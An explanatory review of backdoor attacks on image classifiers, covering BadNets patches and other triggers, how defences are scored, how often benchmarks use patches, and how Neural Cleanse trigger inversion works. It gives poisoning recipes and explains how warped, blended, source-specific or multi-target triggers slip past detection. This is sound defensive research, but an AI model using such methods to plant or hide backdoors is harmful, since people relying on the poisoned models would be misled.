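# Patch Triggers as the Default Threat in Backdoor Benchmarks and Detection Competitions

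## Background: patch backdoors, other triggers, and how defences are scored

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is behaviour hidden in a trained machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a feature chosen by an attacker, called the trigger. An image classifier with a backdoor may label photographs of road signs as accurately as any other classifier, yet classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it has a small yellow square on it. Testing on ordinary photographs will not expose the backdoor, because they don't contain the yellow square.

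Training a large network takes a lot of computing time, so many users outsource training to a cloud provider, or download a network that someone else has trained and adapt it to their own task. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that whoever does the training can plant a backdoor in the network. Its trigger was a patch, a small localised pattern that replaces the pixels in one region of the image. Researchers have since built many other triggers, including colour filters, slight distortions and sunglasses, but the patch is still the usual first test of a new defence. How much passing that test proves depends on details of the attack and the scoring that are easy to confuse.

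### Making a BadNets backdoor

The attacker picks a patch and a target class, draws a random sample of the training images, stamps the patch on each one and changes its label to the target class. Then the network trains as usual on the mixture of clean and poisoned images. (Gu and colleagues added stamped copies and kept the originals; many later implementations overwrite the originals instead.) Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, write the stamping step as a formula, with x for the clean image, p for the pattern and m for a mask:

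x̂ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The pattern replaces the image where the mask is 1, and the image is unchanged where the mask is 0. For a patch, the mask is 0 almost everywhere.

The CIFAR-10 training set, a standard benchmark, has 50,000 small colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with 5,000 in each of ten classes. Suppose an attacker takes 500 of them (1%) from classes other than "aeroplane", adds a white patch of 3 by 3 pixels to the same corner of each, and relabels them all as aeroplanes. The patch covers 9 of an image's 1,024 pixels, just under 0.9%. Of the 5,500 images now labelled "aeroplane", one in eleven shows something else, such as a cat or a truck, with a white square in the corner. The network has to fit those labels, and the square is the only thing the 500 images reliably share. If no clean image has a white square in the same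 place, the square always predicts "aeroplane" in the training set. In their digit experiment, Gu and colleagues checked that the corner they used was always dark in the clean images.

Researchers score a backdoor attack by clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on images without the trigger. If a backdoored model classifies 9,350 of 10,000 test images correctly, its clean accuracy is 93.5%, about the same as a similar model without a backdoor. ASR is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants. If the attacker wants the model to answer "aeroplane", the tester sets aside the 1,000 test images that show aeroplanes, since they would count as successes even without a backdoor, and stamps the patch on the other 9,000. If the model classifies 8,820 of those as aeroplanes, the ASR is 98%. An attacker needs both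 numbers to be high, because a buyer will reject a model with poor clean accuracy before anyone can use the trigger.

The real figures from 2017 were as good as these invented ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel as the trigger and ran all 90 attacks that make a network read one digit as another. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of the triggered digits. On American traffic signs, they used stickers the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. With each sticker, the network labelled more than 90% of the triggered stop signs as speed limits. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

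### Other kinds of trigger

A blended trigger mixes a second picture into the whole image at low opacity. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) used a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise as triggers. Each new pixel is α times the trigger pixel plus (1 − α) times the original pixel. The attacker can keep α small in the training data, where someone might inspect the images, and raise it when using the backdoor.

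A sinusoidal signal adds a wave of brightness across the image, which appears as faint stripes. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) add Δ sin(2πjf/m) to each pixel in column j of an image m columns wide, where Δ is the strength and f the number of cycles. For traffic signs they used Δ = 20 and f = 6, which made the stripes almost invisible.

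Warping shifts an image's existing pixels slightly instead of adding anything to it. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) lay a coarse grid of points over the image, give each point a small random push, and interpolate the pushes smoothly over all the pixels. They use the same pushes for every poisoned image. They asked 40 people, after some training, to tell altered traffic signs from genuine ones. The participants mistook 38.6% of the warped signs for genuine, compared with 8.7% of the patched ones.

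Photo-filter triggers recolour the entire image, for instance with a sepia tone. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls them Instagram triggers. It is the final report of TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection.

An input-specific pattern differs from one image to the next. In the 2020 attack by Nguyen and Tran, a second neural network generates a pattern from each image, and training teaches the classifier to ignore that pattern on any other image. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes a trigger closer to the ordinary patch, a local pattern that varies in both content and position.

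A natural object is something that could appear in a photograph anyway, such as a pair of glasses. Chen and colleagues pasted pictures of sunglasses onto faces, and 57 poisoned images were enough to make a face recogniser identify over 90% of the test faces with those sunglasses as the target person. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used seven real objects as triggers in photographs of ten volunteers.

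These families partly overlap. Sunglasses resemble a large patch because they cover one region of a face, and an input-specific pattern may also be confined to one region.

### What the trigger looks like and how the attack works

Each of these attacks was introduced with its own choices about labels, numerical settings and training, so testing a defence against each one does not by itself show which kind of trigger is hardest to stop.

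| Attack | Trigger | Labels of poisoned images | Amount of poison | Anything extra in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Patch | Changed | 10% of the training set was enough for digits | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Blended image or glasses | Changed | Roughly 50 to 115 images among some 600,000 | None |
| Barni and colleagues | Brightness ramp or sinusoid | Left correct | 20% to 40% of the target class | None |
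| Nguyen and Tran | Pattern made for each image | Changed | 10% of images | A generator network, and mismatched patterns with correct labels |
| Nguyen and Tran | Warp | Changed | 10% of images | Near-miss warps with correct labels |

Every pair of rows differs in something besides the trigger. If a defence stops the attack in the first row but fails against the one in the third, the cause could be the stripes or the labels. Four choices in particular tend to change with the trigger's appearance.

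One is the labelling. Dirty-label poisoning changes the labels of the poisoned images to the target class, as BadNets does. Clean-label poisoning leaves them correct, so the attacker marks only images that already belong to the target class, and a person checking the data finds no cat filed under aeroplanes. This makes the attack harder to carry out. A network can recognise a handwritten 4 by its shape and has little reason to rely on a faint signal as well. When Barni and colleagues marked 20% of the 4s in the training set, the signal turned other digits into 4s only 23% of the time at the strength used in training; with 40% marked, the figure was 69%. They contrast this with the 1% to 4% of corrupted samples that sufficed in earlier work with changed labels. (Such percentages need care. A fifth of one class in ten is only 2% of the whole training set.)

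The attacker also chooses whether the trigger works on every class or on only one source class. If a white square makes the model label every image an aeroplane, a defender can look for a single change that moves all images into one class. In a source-specific attack, which *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) also calls a partial backdoor, the same square might make the model label trucks as aeroplanes but have no effect on images of cats. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI's evaluators built such models by also stamping the patch on images of other classes and keeping those labels correct.

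A defence can also look strong or weak against the same trigger depending on the poison rate. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested rates from 0.1% to 10% in *BackdoorBench*, a large suite of attacks and defences with shared code. Against defences that filter suspicious images out of the training data, more poison mostly meant a higher ASR. Against defences that retrain the finished model on a few clean images, the ASR first rose with the poison rate and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues suggest a reason, based on one attack they examined closely. With 5% poison, the model already classified 99% of the clean images correctly, so retraining had little to change. With 10% poison, it classified only 92% correctly, and retraining moved its weights much further.

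The last choice is whether the attacker adapts to the defence. WaNet is the clearest example, because Nguyen and Tran trained the same warp in two ways. With ordinary poisoning the backdoor worked, but Neural Cleanse detected it. Neural Cleanse uses trigger inversion, which means searching for an input change that forces images into one class, and it flags a model when the change for some class is suspiciously small. The network had learned some pixel-level traces of the warp, and the search found them as a few scattered dots. Nguyen and Tran then added a "noise mode", in which they warped 20% of the training images slightly wrongly and kept the correct labels, so that the network had to learn the exact warp. The resulting models passed Neural Cleanse on all four datasets.

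So even a whole-image trigger needed the extra training to evade a defence that searches for patches. It is hard to say how much of the final success came from the warp and how much from noise mode, because Nguyen and Tran did not test a patch trigger with equivalent training, such as slightly wrong patches with correct labels.

### What defenders do, and how to score them

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, distinguishes three tasks: finding the malicious examples in a training set, deciding whether a model has a backdoor, and removing the backdoor. Recovering the trigger is a fourth task, often done as a step towards one of the others.

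The natural scores for a defence that looks for poisoned data are the share of poisoned images it catches and the share of clean images it wrongly discards. In the example above, a filter might catch 450 of the 500 poisoned images (a detection rate of 90%) and discard 990 of the 49,500 clean ones (a false-alarm rate of 2%). Even with these rates, about two thirds of the images it discards are clean. It also misses fifty poisoned images, and the only way to find out whether those are enough to implant the backdoor is to train a model on the remaining data.

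A detector that flags backdoored models takes a trained model and returns a probability that it contains a backdoor. Testers run the detector on a mix of clean and backdoored models and usually summarise the results with ROC-AUC, the probability that it scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. If three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, there are nine ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one. The backdoored model scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

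Cross-entropy depends on the probabilities themselves, not only on how they rank the models. For each model, the penalty is −ln(p) if the model has a backdoor and −ln(1 − p) if it is clean, where p is the detector's probability that the model has a backdoor. The score is the average penalty, so lower is better. A detector that gives 0.5 for every model scores 0.693, which is the baseline to beat. Confident mistakes carry large penalties. For a clean model, the penalty is 4.6 when p is 0.99 and infinite when p is exactly 1.

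A detector can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The six scores above give a cross-entropy of about 0.43. Dividing them all by ten keeps their order, so the ROC-AUC stays at 0.89, but the cross-entropy rises to 1.42, about twice what a detector would get by answering 0.5 every time. TrojAI first used cross-entropy as its main measure and later moved to ROC-AUC for roughly this reason. According to Reese and colleagues, the early detectors were often right but poorly calibrated, and the teams were spending their time adjusting probabilities and clipping extreme answers to avoid the harshest penalties.

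ROC-AUC also has a weakness, because it does not account for the choice of threshold for flagging a model. A detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would do well in a contest where half the models have backdoors, but someone who used it to check 1,000 downloaded models, one of them backdoored, would get about 100 false alarms. Either score also applies only to the collection of models used to compute it. NIST, the US standards institute that ran the TrojAI leaderboard, warned there that its cross-entropy figures described performance on that dataset and did not measure a detector's general quality.

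A tester can score a recovered trigger in two ways. One is to compare the recovered patch with the true one, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. If a guess of 12 pixels includes 6 of the true 9, the two patches cover 15 pixels in total, and the score is 6/15, or 0.4. The other is to stamp the recovered pattern on fresh images and measure its ASR, whatever it looks like. The overlap score is useful only for triggers that occupy a region, not for a warp or a colour filter, which affects every pixel.

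Removal involves a trade, since a defender can always destroy a backdoor by wrecking the model. Wu and colleagues use a defence effectiveness rate that counts both sides:

DER = (max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

If a defence lowers the example model's ASR from 98% to 5% and its clean accuracy from 93.5% to 92%, its DER is (0.93 − 0.015 + 1) / 2, or about 0.96. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, so a DER of 0.6 is only 0.1 better than no defence. TrojAI's equivalent, called fidelity, multiplies the fraction of the ASR removed by the fraction of clean accuracy kept. The same defence has a fidelity of about 0.93, and doing nothing scores zero.

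Neither formula measures whether the model now classifies triggered images correctly. The model may stop classifying a stamped truck as an aeroplane but misclassify it as a frog instead. Wu and colleagues therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model labels correctly.

### Why the patch came first

Patch triggers are popular in large part because they are easy to implement. In a typical image library, one line of code sets a square of pixels to white and a second changes the label. The attacker needs no generator network, no photographs of people in sunglasses and no special training mode. Gu and colleagues had to adjust ordinary training settings, such as the step size, for some of their digit attacks, but all of those attacks then worked. Subtler triggers are harder to get working. Barni and colleagues used a smooth brightness ramp on handwritten digits,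 which have plain dark backgrounds, but found it unsuitable for traffic signs, where the network could hardly distinguish it from the texture. They switched to the sinusoid for the signs, and in many cases had to make it stronger at test time for the attack to succeed.

A patch is also easy to explain. NIST's *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, a talk about TrojAI, introduces the problem to newcomers using a few stop signs with yellow squares on them.

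Convenience also affects which attacks benchmarks include. Wu and colleagues chose attacks for BackdoorBench partly because they were classic or recent and partly because they were easy to implement and reproduce, and they left out methods with many settings or unstable results. This rule is sensible for shared software, and BackdoorBench still contains a wide range of triggers. But BadNets fits the rule better than almost any other attack, so it will appear in nearly any suite built this way. It is a useful first test, since a defence that cannot handle a white square in the corner is not worth testing further. However, a defence's success against BadNets is only weak evidence that it works against other triggers. In Wu and colleagues' own results, most defences removed BadNets easily, but the blended trigger, which is just as old, survived most of them on all four datasets.

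## Surveys and counts: which triggers defence papers and benchmark suites use

In a literature study published in November 2025, Abad and colleagues examined 183 papers proposing backdoor defences and concluded that most evaluations use "simple, visible patch-based triggers". Their figures show that researchers keep returning to a few old attacks, but of the three that the study singles out as common, only BadNets uses a patch.

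### The 183 defence papers

Abad and colleagues collected the 181 papers on backdoor defences that appeared between 2018 and 2025 at four leading security conferences (S&P, USENIX Security, NDSS and CCS) and five leading AI conferences (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, CVPR and AAAI). They added two defences published elsewhere, STRIP and Fine-Pruning, because these are the second and third most popular baselines for comparing new defences. They reviewed all 183 papers by hand and recorded the same facts about each, including the datasets, the names and characteristics of the attacks, the poison rates, what the defender knows in advance, and whether the authors tried an adaptive attack.

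Of the 181 papers, 22 appeared before 2022 and 135 in 2023 or later, according to the study's table of venues. Blended, input-specific and warped triggers had all appeared by 2021, so nearly all the authors had alternatives to the patch. The count for 2025 is incomplete because that year's NeurIPS had not yet taken place. The study also leaves out journals and smaller security conferences, where the choice of triggers may differ.

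| What Abad and colleagues counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Papers that evaluate on MNIST or CIFAR-10 | Over 73% |
| Papers that evaluate on ImageNet-1K, a far larger and harder dataset | About 20% |
| Papers that consider an adaptive attacker | About 58% |
| Papers that report how stealthy the attack is | 9 of 183 |
| Attacks tested in a typical paper | One to five |
| Most common poison rates | 1% and 5% |
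| Most common attacks | BadNets and Blend |

Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that 73% of defences are evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but in their conclusion that 73% are evaluated *only* on those two. The introduction is more likely to be right, since they also found that papers most often use three datasets. Some of the 183 papers are about text, graphs or malware, where neither dataset is of use, so the share among the image papers must be higher than 73%.

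By the study's count, 58% of papers test their defences against attackers who know about them (about 55% at the AI conferences and 67% at the security conferences), which conflicts with the claim in its introduction that authors almost never do. These adaptive tests are a weak guarantee, because the people who propose a defence usually design the attack too and have little reason to look for the strongest one. The figure also doesn't measure what the triggers look like, since an attacker can adapt the training and still use a white square.

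The nine papers on stealthiness are those that reported results on how well the attack hides, and other papers may also have used stealthy triggers. For example, a paper that tested its defence against WaNet's nearly invisible warps would not be among the nine if it printed no measure of how far the warped images differed from the originals. The figure is good evidence that researchers seldom measure stealth, but it is a poor guide to which attacks they run.

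### Blend and SIG change the whole image

The claim about patches rests mainly on the ranking of attacks. BadNets and Blend are the most common, and SIG is also in the top five. Blend (Chen and colleagues) uses a blended trigger and SIG (Barni and colleagues) uses a sinusoidal signal, both of which cover the whole image.

Abad and colleagues give no percentage for patches, and whether their claim is true depends on what they were counting. If they mean that most papers test at least one patch, they are almost certainly right, given how popular BadNets is. If they mean that most of the attacks tested are patches, the claim is much less clear, since a paper that used BadNets, Blend and SIG would have one patch and two whole-image triggers. The most damaging possibility is that most papers test only patches, but this is unlikely because Blend is beside BadNets at the top of the ranking. The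 spreadsheet records the name of every attack, so someone could settle the question by sorting those names by trigger type.

The study also misdates SIG. It gives 2021 and cites a paper by Fields and colleagues on detecting trojans from the traces they leave in a network's weights, which does not introduce SIG. Barni and colleagues presented the attack in 2019, the year given in both the BackdoorBench paper by Wu and colleagues and *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023). The error matters because Abad and colleagues use SIG as the newest of the five most common attacks to show how far evaluation lags behind attack research. With the right date, SIG may no longer be the newest. But if the study dates the other four correctly, none of the five is later than 2021, and its point about old attacks stands.

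SIG is also an awkward example for another of their complaints, that defenders mostly ignore clean-label attacks, because it is a clean-label attack itself.

How visible the common triggers are depends partly on their settings. BackdoorBench classifies both Blended (its name for Blend) and SIG as invisible. Yet in *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*, Wu, Chen and colleagues list a Hello Kitty cartoon at 20% opacity for Blended and a strength of 40 for SIG. That strength is twice what Barni and colleagues used to make SIG's stripes almost invisible on traffic signs. In the January 2024 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues classify Blended as invisible in a table, but remark a few pages later that it gives up stealth for effectiveness.

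"Static" is a safer description than "visible" or "patch". BadNets, Blend and SIG all add one fixed pattern to every poisoned image. Abad and colleagues found only one case of a dynamically generated trigger. They presumably mean one of the five most common attacks, because individual papers use such triggers fairly often. The counts support the criticism that researchers rely on old, fixed-pattern attacks, most of which change the labels, but they do not establish that most of the patterns are patches.

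### What individual papers test

Attack lists in recent papers also include a mix of trigger types. *BAN* (2024), which proposes a method for detecting backdoored models, lists seven attacks. Only BadNets uses a plain fixed patch, which measures 3 by 3 pixels. The others include Blend, WaNet, the input-specific patterns of Nguyen and Tran, and BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours in an image. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* lists nine attacks, of which four use local patterns and five affect the whole image. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) tests six, including BadNets, Blended, WaNet and a smooth low-frequency pattern.

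Surveys that run their own experiments use similar attacks. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) compares defences on eight attacks, again including BadNets, Blended and WaNet. Abad and colleagues picked five attacks and only one patch.

The patch attack BadNets is in all five lists, but so are Blended and WaNet. Five papers are a tiny sample, and their choices are not independent. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, for instance, took its attacks from BackdoorBench. A suite of ready-made attacks saves its users weeks of programming, but it also influences which triggers they test.

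Counting triggers by attack name can be misleading, because papers sometimes use one name for different patterns or different names for the same pattern. *BAN* uses random noise for its Blend attack, whereas BackdoorBench uses a Hello Kitty image, so two papers that report results on "Blend" may have used quite different pictures. *BAN* also includes an attack called Adap-Blend, which mixes in Hello Kitty at 20% opacity, just as BackdoorBench does for ordinary Blended. Counting by name would treat these as two triggers, though the pattern is the same and the attacks differ in how the attacker prepares the training data.

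### The attacks in BackdoorBench and other suites

A benchmark suite is easier to audit than a body of papers because its designers publish the full list of attacks. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts triggers into patches, blended or frequency patterns, semantic triggers (meaningful features such as a pair of glasses) and transformations. The table below groups the attacks in BackdoorBench roughly the same way. The division between local triggers (patches) and global triggers (which cover the whole image) comes from Wu and colleagues. The split between the two whole-image rows is looser, and some attacks could go in either.

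| Type of trigger | In the 2022 version | Added by January 2024 | Added by July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local pattern | BadNets, LC, Input-aware | Blind, TrojanNN | TaCT, BELT |
| Picture or signal spread over the whole image | Blended, SIG, LF, SSBA | LIRA, CTRL, FTrojan, ReFool, PoisonInk | Adap-Blend, Marksman |
| Transformation of the whole image | WaNet | BppAttack | None |

Patches have never been the majority in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. It began in 2022 with eight attacks, of which three were local (38%). The January 2024 version had five local attacks out of sixteen (31%), and the July 2024 version had seven out of twenty (35%). Their peer-reviewed article, published in August 2025, also gives the total as twenty.

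Even 35% overstates how much of the suite resembles BadNets. LC, the label-consistent attack, uses a patch but leaves the labels correct. TaCT makes the patch work only on chosen source classes. Input-aware, by Nguyen and Tran, uses a different trigger for each input. BackdoorBench sets its mask to cover 3.2% of the image, or about 33 pixels in CIFAR-10, compared with nine for the BadNets square. BELT, released in 2024, was designed to help older attacks such as BadNets evade modern defences, so a test that uses a patch is not always outdated.

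According to the same table in Wu and colleagues, fifteen of BackdoorBench's twenty attacks change the labels of the poisoned images, and fourteen use the same trigger for every image. WaNet is not among the fourteen, because its fixed warp moves different pixels in different photographs. Dirty labels and fixed triggers are therefore the norm in BackdoorBench, as they are among the attacks Abad and colleagues found most common, but only a minority of its attacks use local patterns.

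None of the twenty attacks uses a real object as its trigger, as early experiments did with sunglasses and Post-it notes. Testing a defence against the entire suite therefore wouldn't show how well it works against a trigger that someone could wear. Simply dividing the attacks into patches and everything else would hide this gap.

These papers report many evaluations, mostly because they test many settings rather than many kinds of trigger. In 2022, Wu and colleagues ran eight attacks against nine defences and with no defence, then repeated these 80 combinations across five poison rates, four datasets and five model architectures, for a total of 8,000 runs. Each attack accounts for 1,000 runs, so the three with local triggers account for 3,000. The 2024 paper pairs twelve attacks with sixteen defences, at five poison rates on four datasets and four architectures. A full grid would contain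 15,360 evaluations, but the paper reports 11,492, so some combinations must be missing. Unless these are spread evenly, the share of patches among the results will differ from their share among the attacks.

Other suites are harder to classify by trigger type. Wu and colleagues describe TrojanZoo, which has eight attacks and fourteen defences, as the suite closest to their own. Its analyses include the effects of trigger size and transparency, which are natural to vary in a patch but make little sense for a warp. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2024) built BackdoorMBTI for text and audio as well as images, so the share of patch triggers is meaningful only for the image part.

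### How the mix of triggers changes a headline score

The share of patches matters most when researchers average over all the triggers and report a single number. Suppose that a detector catches 95% of models with patch backdoors and 55% of models with any other kind. If patches make up 80% of the backdoored models in a benchmark, its average is

0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 55 = 87%

If they make up 20%, the average is

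0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 55 = 63%

The detector is the same in both cases. Its score rises by four points for every ten-percentage-point increase in the benchmark's share of patch triggers, because its detection rate is 40 points higher for patches than for other triggers.

The mix can also determine which of two detectors looks better. Suppose we compare the first detector, A, with a second, B, that catches 80% of backdoored models whatever the trigger.

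| Share of patches among backdoored models | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 80% |
| 35%, as in BackdoorBench's list of attacks | 69% | 80% |
| 20% | 63% | 80% |

Detector A wins only if patches make up more than 62.5% of the backdoored models. A team that developed its method on a benchmark full of patches would choose A, which would be the wrong choice if attackers later used mostly warps and blends.

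The same distortion can affect apparent progress. Suppose an earlier version of detector A caught 75% of patch backdoors and, like the new version, 55% of the others. On the benchmark with 80% patches, the new version raises the score from 71% to 87%, which looks like a major advance. On the benchmark with 20% patches, the score rises only from 59% to 63%. The overall scores don't show that all of the improvement is on patches.

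These figures leave out clean models, which any detection benchmark needs. If half the models are clean and detector A correctly passes 90% of them, its overall accuracy is 88.5% with many patches and 76.5% with few, so the gap between the two benchmarks shrinks from 24 points to 12. Including clean models can therefore make a benchmark look less sensitive to the choice of triggers than it is.

An average score can also hide a weakness against patches. A detector that caught 55% of patch backdoors and 95% of the others would score 81% on a benchmark with BackdoorBench's proportions, and a reader might not realise that it misses nearly half of the simplest attacks. Benchmarks can solve this problem by reporting a separate score for each type of trigger, rather than by making patches rarer, provided that the types differ in ways that matter to the defence.

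Triggers differ in more than appearance. Abad and colleagues note that WaNet is hard to see in the image but leaves clear traces in the network's internal features, while Adap-Blend is visible in the image but hard to find in the features. They recommend choosing attacks that hide in different places rather than adding more attacks with the same properties. By that standard, testing a defence that inspects internal features against both WaNet and Adap-Blend would be more informative than testing it against five patches of different colours.

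## Theory: why small fixed patches suit trigger inversion

Small patches are easy for trigger inversion to find because they limit how large the smallest successful change can be. If nine white pixels make a model label any image an aeroplane, the smallest change that does this can't be larger than nine pixels, so a search for small changes should find something. If the trigger recolours the whole image, we know only that the smallest change is no larger than the whole image, which is true of every class in every model.

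### How Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) built a detector on this idea, and most later inversion methods follow its design. The defender has the trained model and some correctly labelled clean images, but no triggered images. Because the defender does not know the target class, the method treats each class in turn as a possible target.

For a candidate class t, Neural Cleanse uses the stamping formula from BadNets, but now the mask m and the pattern p are unknown:

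x̂ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

It looks for the m and p that minimise the following sum over the clean images x:

loss(f(x̂), t) + λ‖m‖₁

Here f is the model. The loss is cross-entropy, which is small when the model confidently puts the stamped images in class t. The term ‖m‖₁ is the sum of all the values in the mask, so it measures the size of the trigger, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises size. The search could cover every image with a picture of an aeroplane if λ were zero, and would leave the images unchanged if λ were huge. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the model still puts more than 99% of the stamped images in class t.

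An attacker's patch has a mask of zeros and ones, but the search also allows values in between. This means the search can use gradient descent, the method that trains the network, which improves a solution in many small steps. A pixel can go from 30% covered to 20% covered, whereas a mask of only zeros and ones would force it to switch between fully covered and uncovered.

Now write |T| for the size of the attacker's trigger and δ(t) for the size of the smallest trigger that works for the target class. Then

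δ(t) ≤ |T|

because the attacker's trigger is itself one of the triggers that work. A class without a backdoor has no such shortcut. To make a cat look like a truck to a clean model, the search has to paint in something truck-like, which usually takes many more pixels. If |T| is far below what the clean classes need, the target class stands out.

The inequality guarantees that a small solution exists when the trigger is small, though the optimiser still has to find it. A large trigger may also have a small solution, because the network may have learned to respond to only part of the trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues saw this in two face-recognition models that other researchers had backdoored, one with a square and one with a watermark. The original masks had sizes of about 3,500 and 3,600, but Neural Cleanse found working triggers of about 310 and 570 in different parts of the image. A whole-image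 trigger can also leave a small shortcut, as WaNet did without its noise mode, but the inequality does not guarantee one.

### The outlier test

The search produces one mask size for each class, and the defender has to decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. To judge this, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median.

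Suppose a model with ten classes gives these mask sizes:

9, 58, 61, 63, 66, 70, 72, 75, 79, 84

The median is 68, halfway between 66 and 70. The distances from 68 are 59, 10, 7, 5, 2, 2, 4, 7, 11 and 16, and their median, the MAD, is 7. Neural Cleanse multiplies the MAD by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the data follow a normal distribution. The first class therefore has an anomaly index of 59 / (1.4826 × 7), or about 5.7. The method flags any class with an unusually small mask and an index above 2, so it flags this one.

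An ordinary standard deviation would work less well, because the outlier inflates it. In this example, the first class would be less than three standard deviations below the mean.

Now suppose the attacker had used a colour filter over the whole image, and the smallest mask the search can find for the target class has size 70 instead of 9. The median becomes 70 and the MAD 6. The smallest mask across all classes is now 58, which belongs to a clean class and has an index of only 1.3. The test flags nothing, although the backdoor works as well as before.

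The cut-off between these two cases depends on the clean classes. If their nine masks stay the same, the test flags a target-class mask below about 47 and passes one of 48. In a 32-by-32-pixel image, 47 fully covered pixels are 4.6% of the area. If the clean-class masks were twice as large and twice as spread out, the test would catch triggers up to twice as large.

A trigger can therefore be quite large and still be small enough to detect. Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged a white square on German traffic signs and found that detection failed once it exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was 18% on handwritten digits and 39% on a face dataset with 1,283 people. They attribute the difference to the number of classes. With more classes, a trigger that forces all images into one clean class has to be larger, so a backdoor's trigger can also be larger before the two become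 hard to tell apart.

The main experiment covered six backdoored models. Four had a white square covering about 1% of the image, and the other two were the face-recognition models with triggers covering 7%. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and all the matching clean models scored below 2. On the traffic signs, the recovered patch was in the same place as the true one and had a size of 14.7, compared with 16. These results are good, but none of the triggers came near the size limit. The method was also less precise about the target class. In the model with 1,283 people, it flagged the right person and 23 others.

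### What the search assumes

Each part of the method depends on some property of the trigger.

| Assumption | Where it enters | A trigger that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Small | The penalty on the mask, and the outlier test | A reflection or colour filter over the whole image |
| Localised | The mask must be close to zero almost everywhere | A blended picture |
| Fixed | One mask and one pattern serve for all images | A pattern made for each image, or a warp |
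| Works on every class | The search uses images from all the other classes | A source-specific patch |
| Few target classes | The median has to represent clean classes | Separate patches for many classes |

The first two assumptions are really one, because ‖m‖₁ sums the mask values regardless of their position. Nine scattered pixels therefore have the same norm as a 3-by-3 square. Some later methods, however, require the pixels to be close together. Reese and colleagues describe TopoTrigger, a TrojAI method that penalises a recovered trigger for having many separate pieces. The penalty helps it recover patches by ruling out scattered specks that can also fool a clean model, but it ties the search even more closely to patches.

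A blended trigger fits the stamping formula exactly. For a cartoon at 20% opacity, m is 0.2 at every pixel and p is the cartoon. On a CIFAR-10 image, the size of that mask is 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205, compared with 9 for the small white square. It would be the largest mask in the ten-class example. The size penalty steers the search away from this mask, and the outlier test would not flag it even if the search found it. *Pick your Poison* (2023) makes the same point about triggers that look like natural reflections. They hardly change how an image looks to a person, but their masks are large, so the test can miss the backdoor even if the search reconstructs the trigger correctly.

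Warps and rotations don't fit the formula. When an image shifts to the right, each pixel takes its new colour from a neighbour, and the neighbours differ from one photograph to the next, so no single pattern p can reproduce the change. In *BATT*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) used a 16-degree rotation as a trigger for traffic signs. Neural Cleanse recovered a recognisable white square from a BadNets model but only a meaningless pattern from theirs. However, they also rotated the remaining training images by random angles of up to 10 degrees and kept the correct labels, so the training may explain part of the result, as with WaNet's noise mode.

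The last two rows of the table show that an attacker can hinder Neural Cleanse using only plain patches. If a patch works only on trucks, a search for a trigger that also works on cats, birds and ships may not find a small one. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest searching each pair of source and target classes separately, and they detected a backdoor of this kind on handwritten digits. With ten classes, that means 90 searches instead of ten.

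They also planted separate patches for several target classes in the traffic-sign model. Once more than 8 of the 43 classes had a backdoor, the outlier test became unreliable because small masks were no longer unusual. The search still recovered the right patches, and a person looking at them could have recognised the problem. Several patches for the same class caused less trouble. One run found only one of nine white squares in different positions, but three rounds of searching and repairing the model brought the attack success rate of all nine below 5%.

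### K-Arm: the same assumption at lower cost

The number of searches is a serious obstacle for models with many classes. With N classes, there are N possible targets for a universal trigger and N(N − 1) source-target pairs, so covering both takes N² searches. That is 100 for ten classes and a million for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

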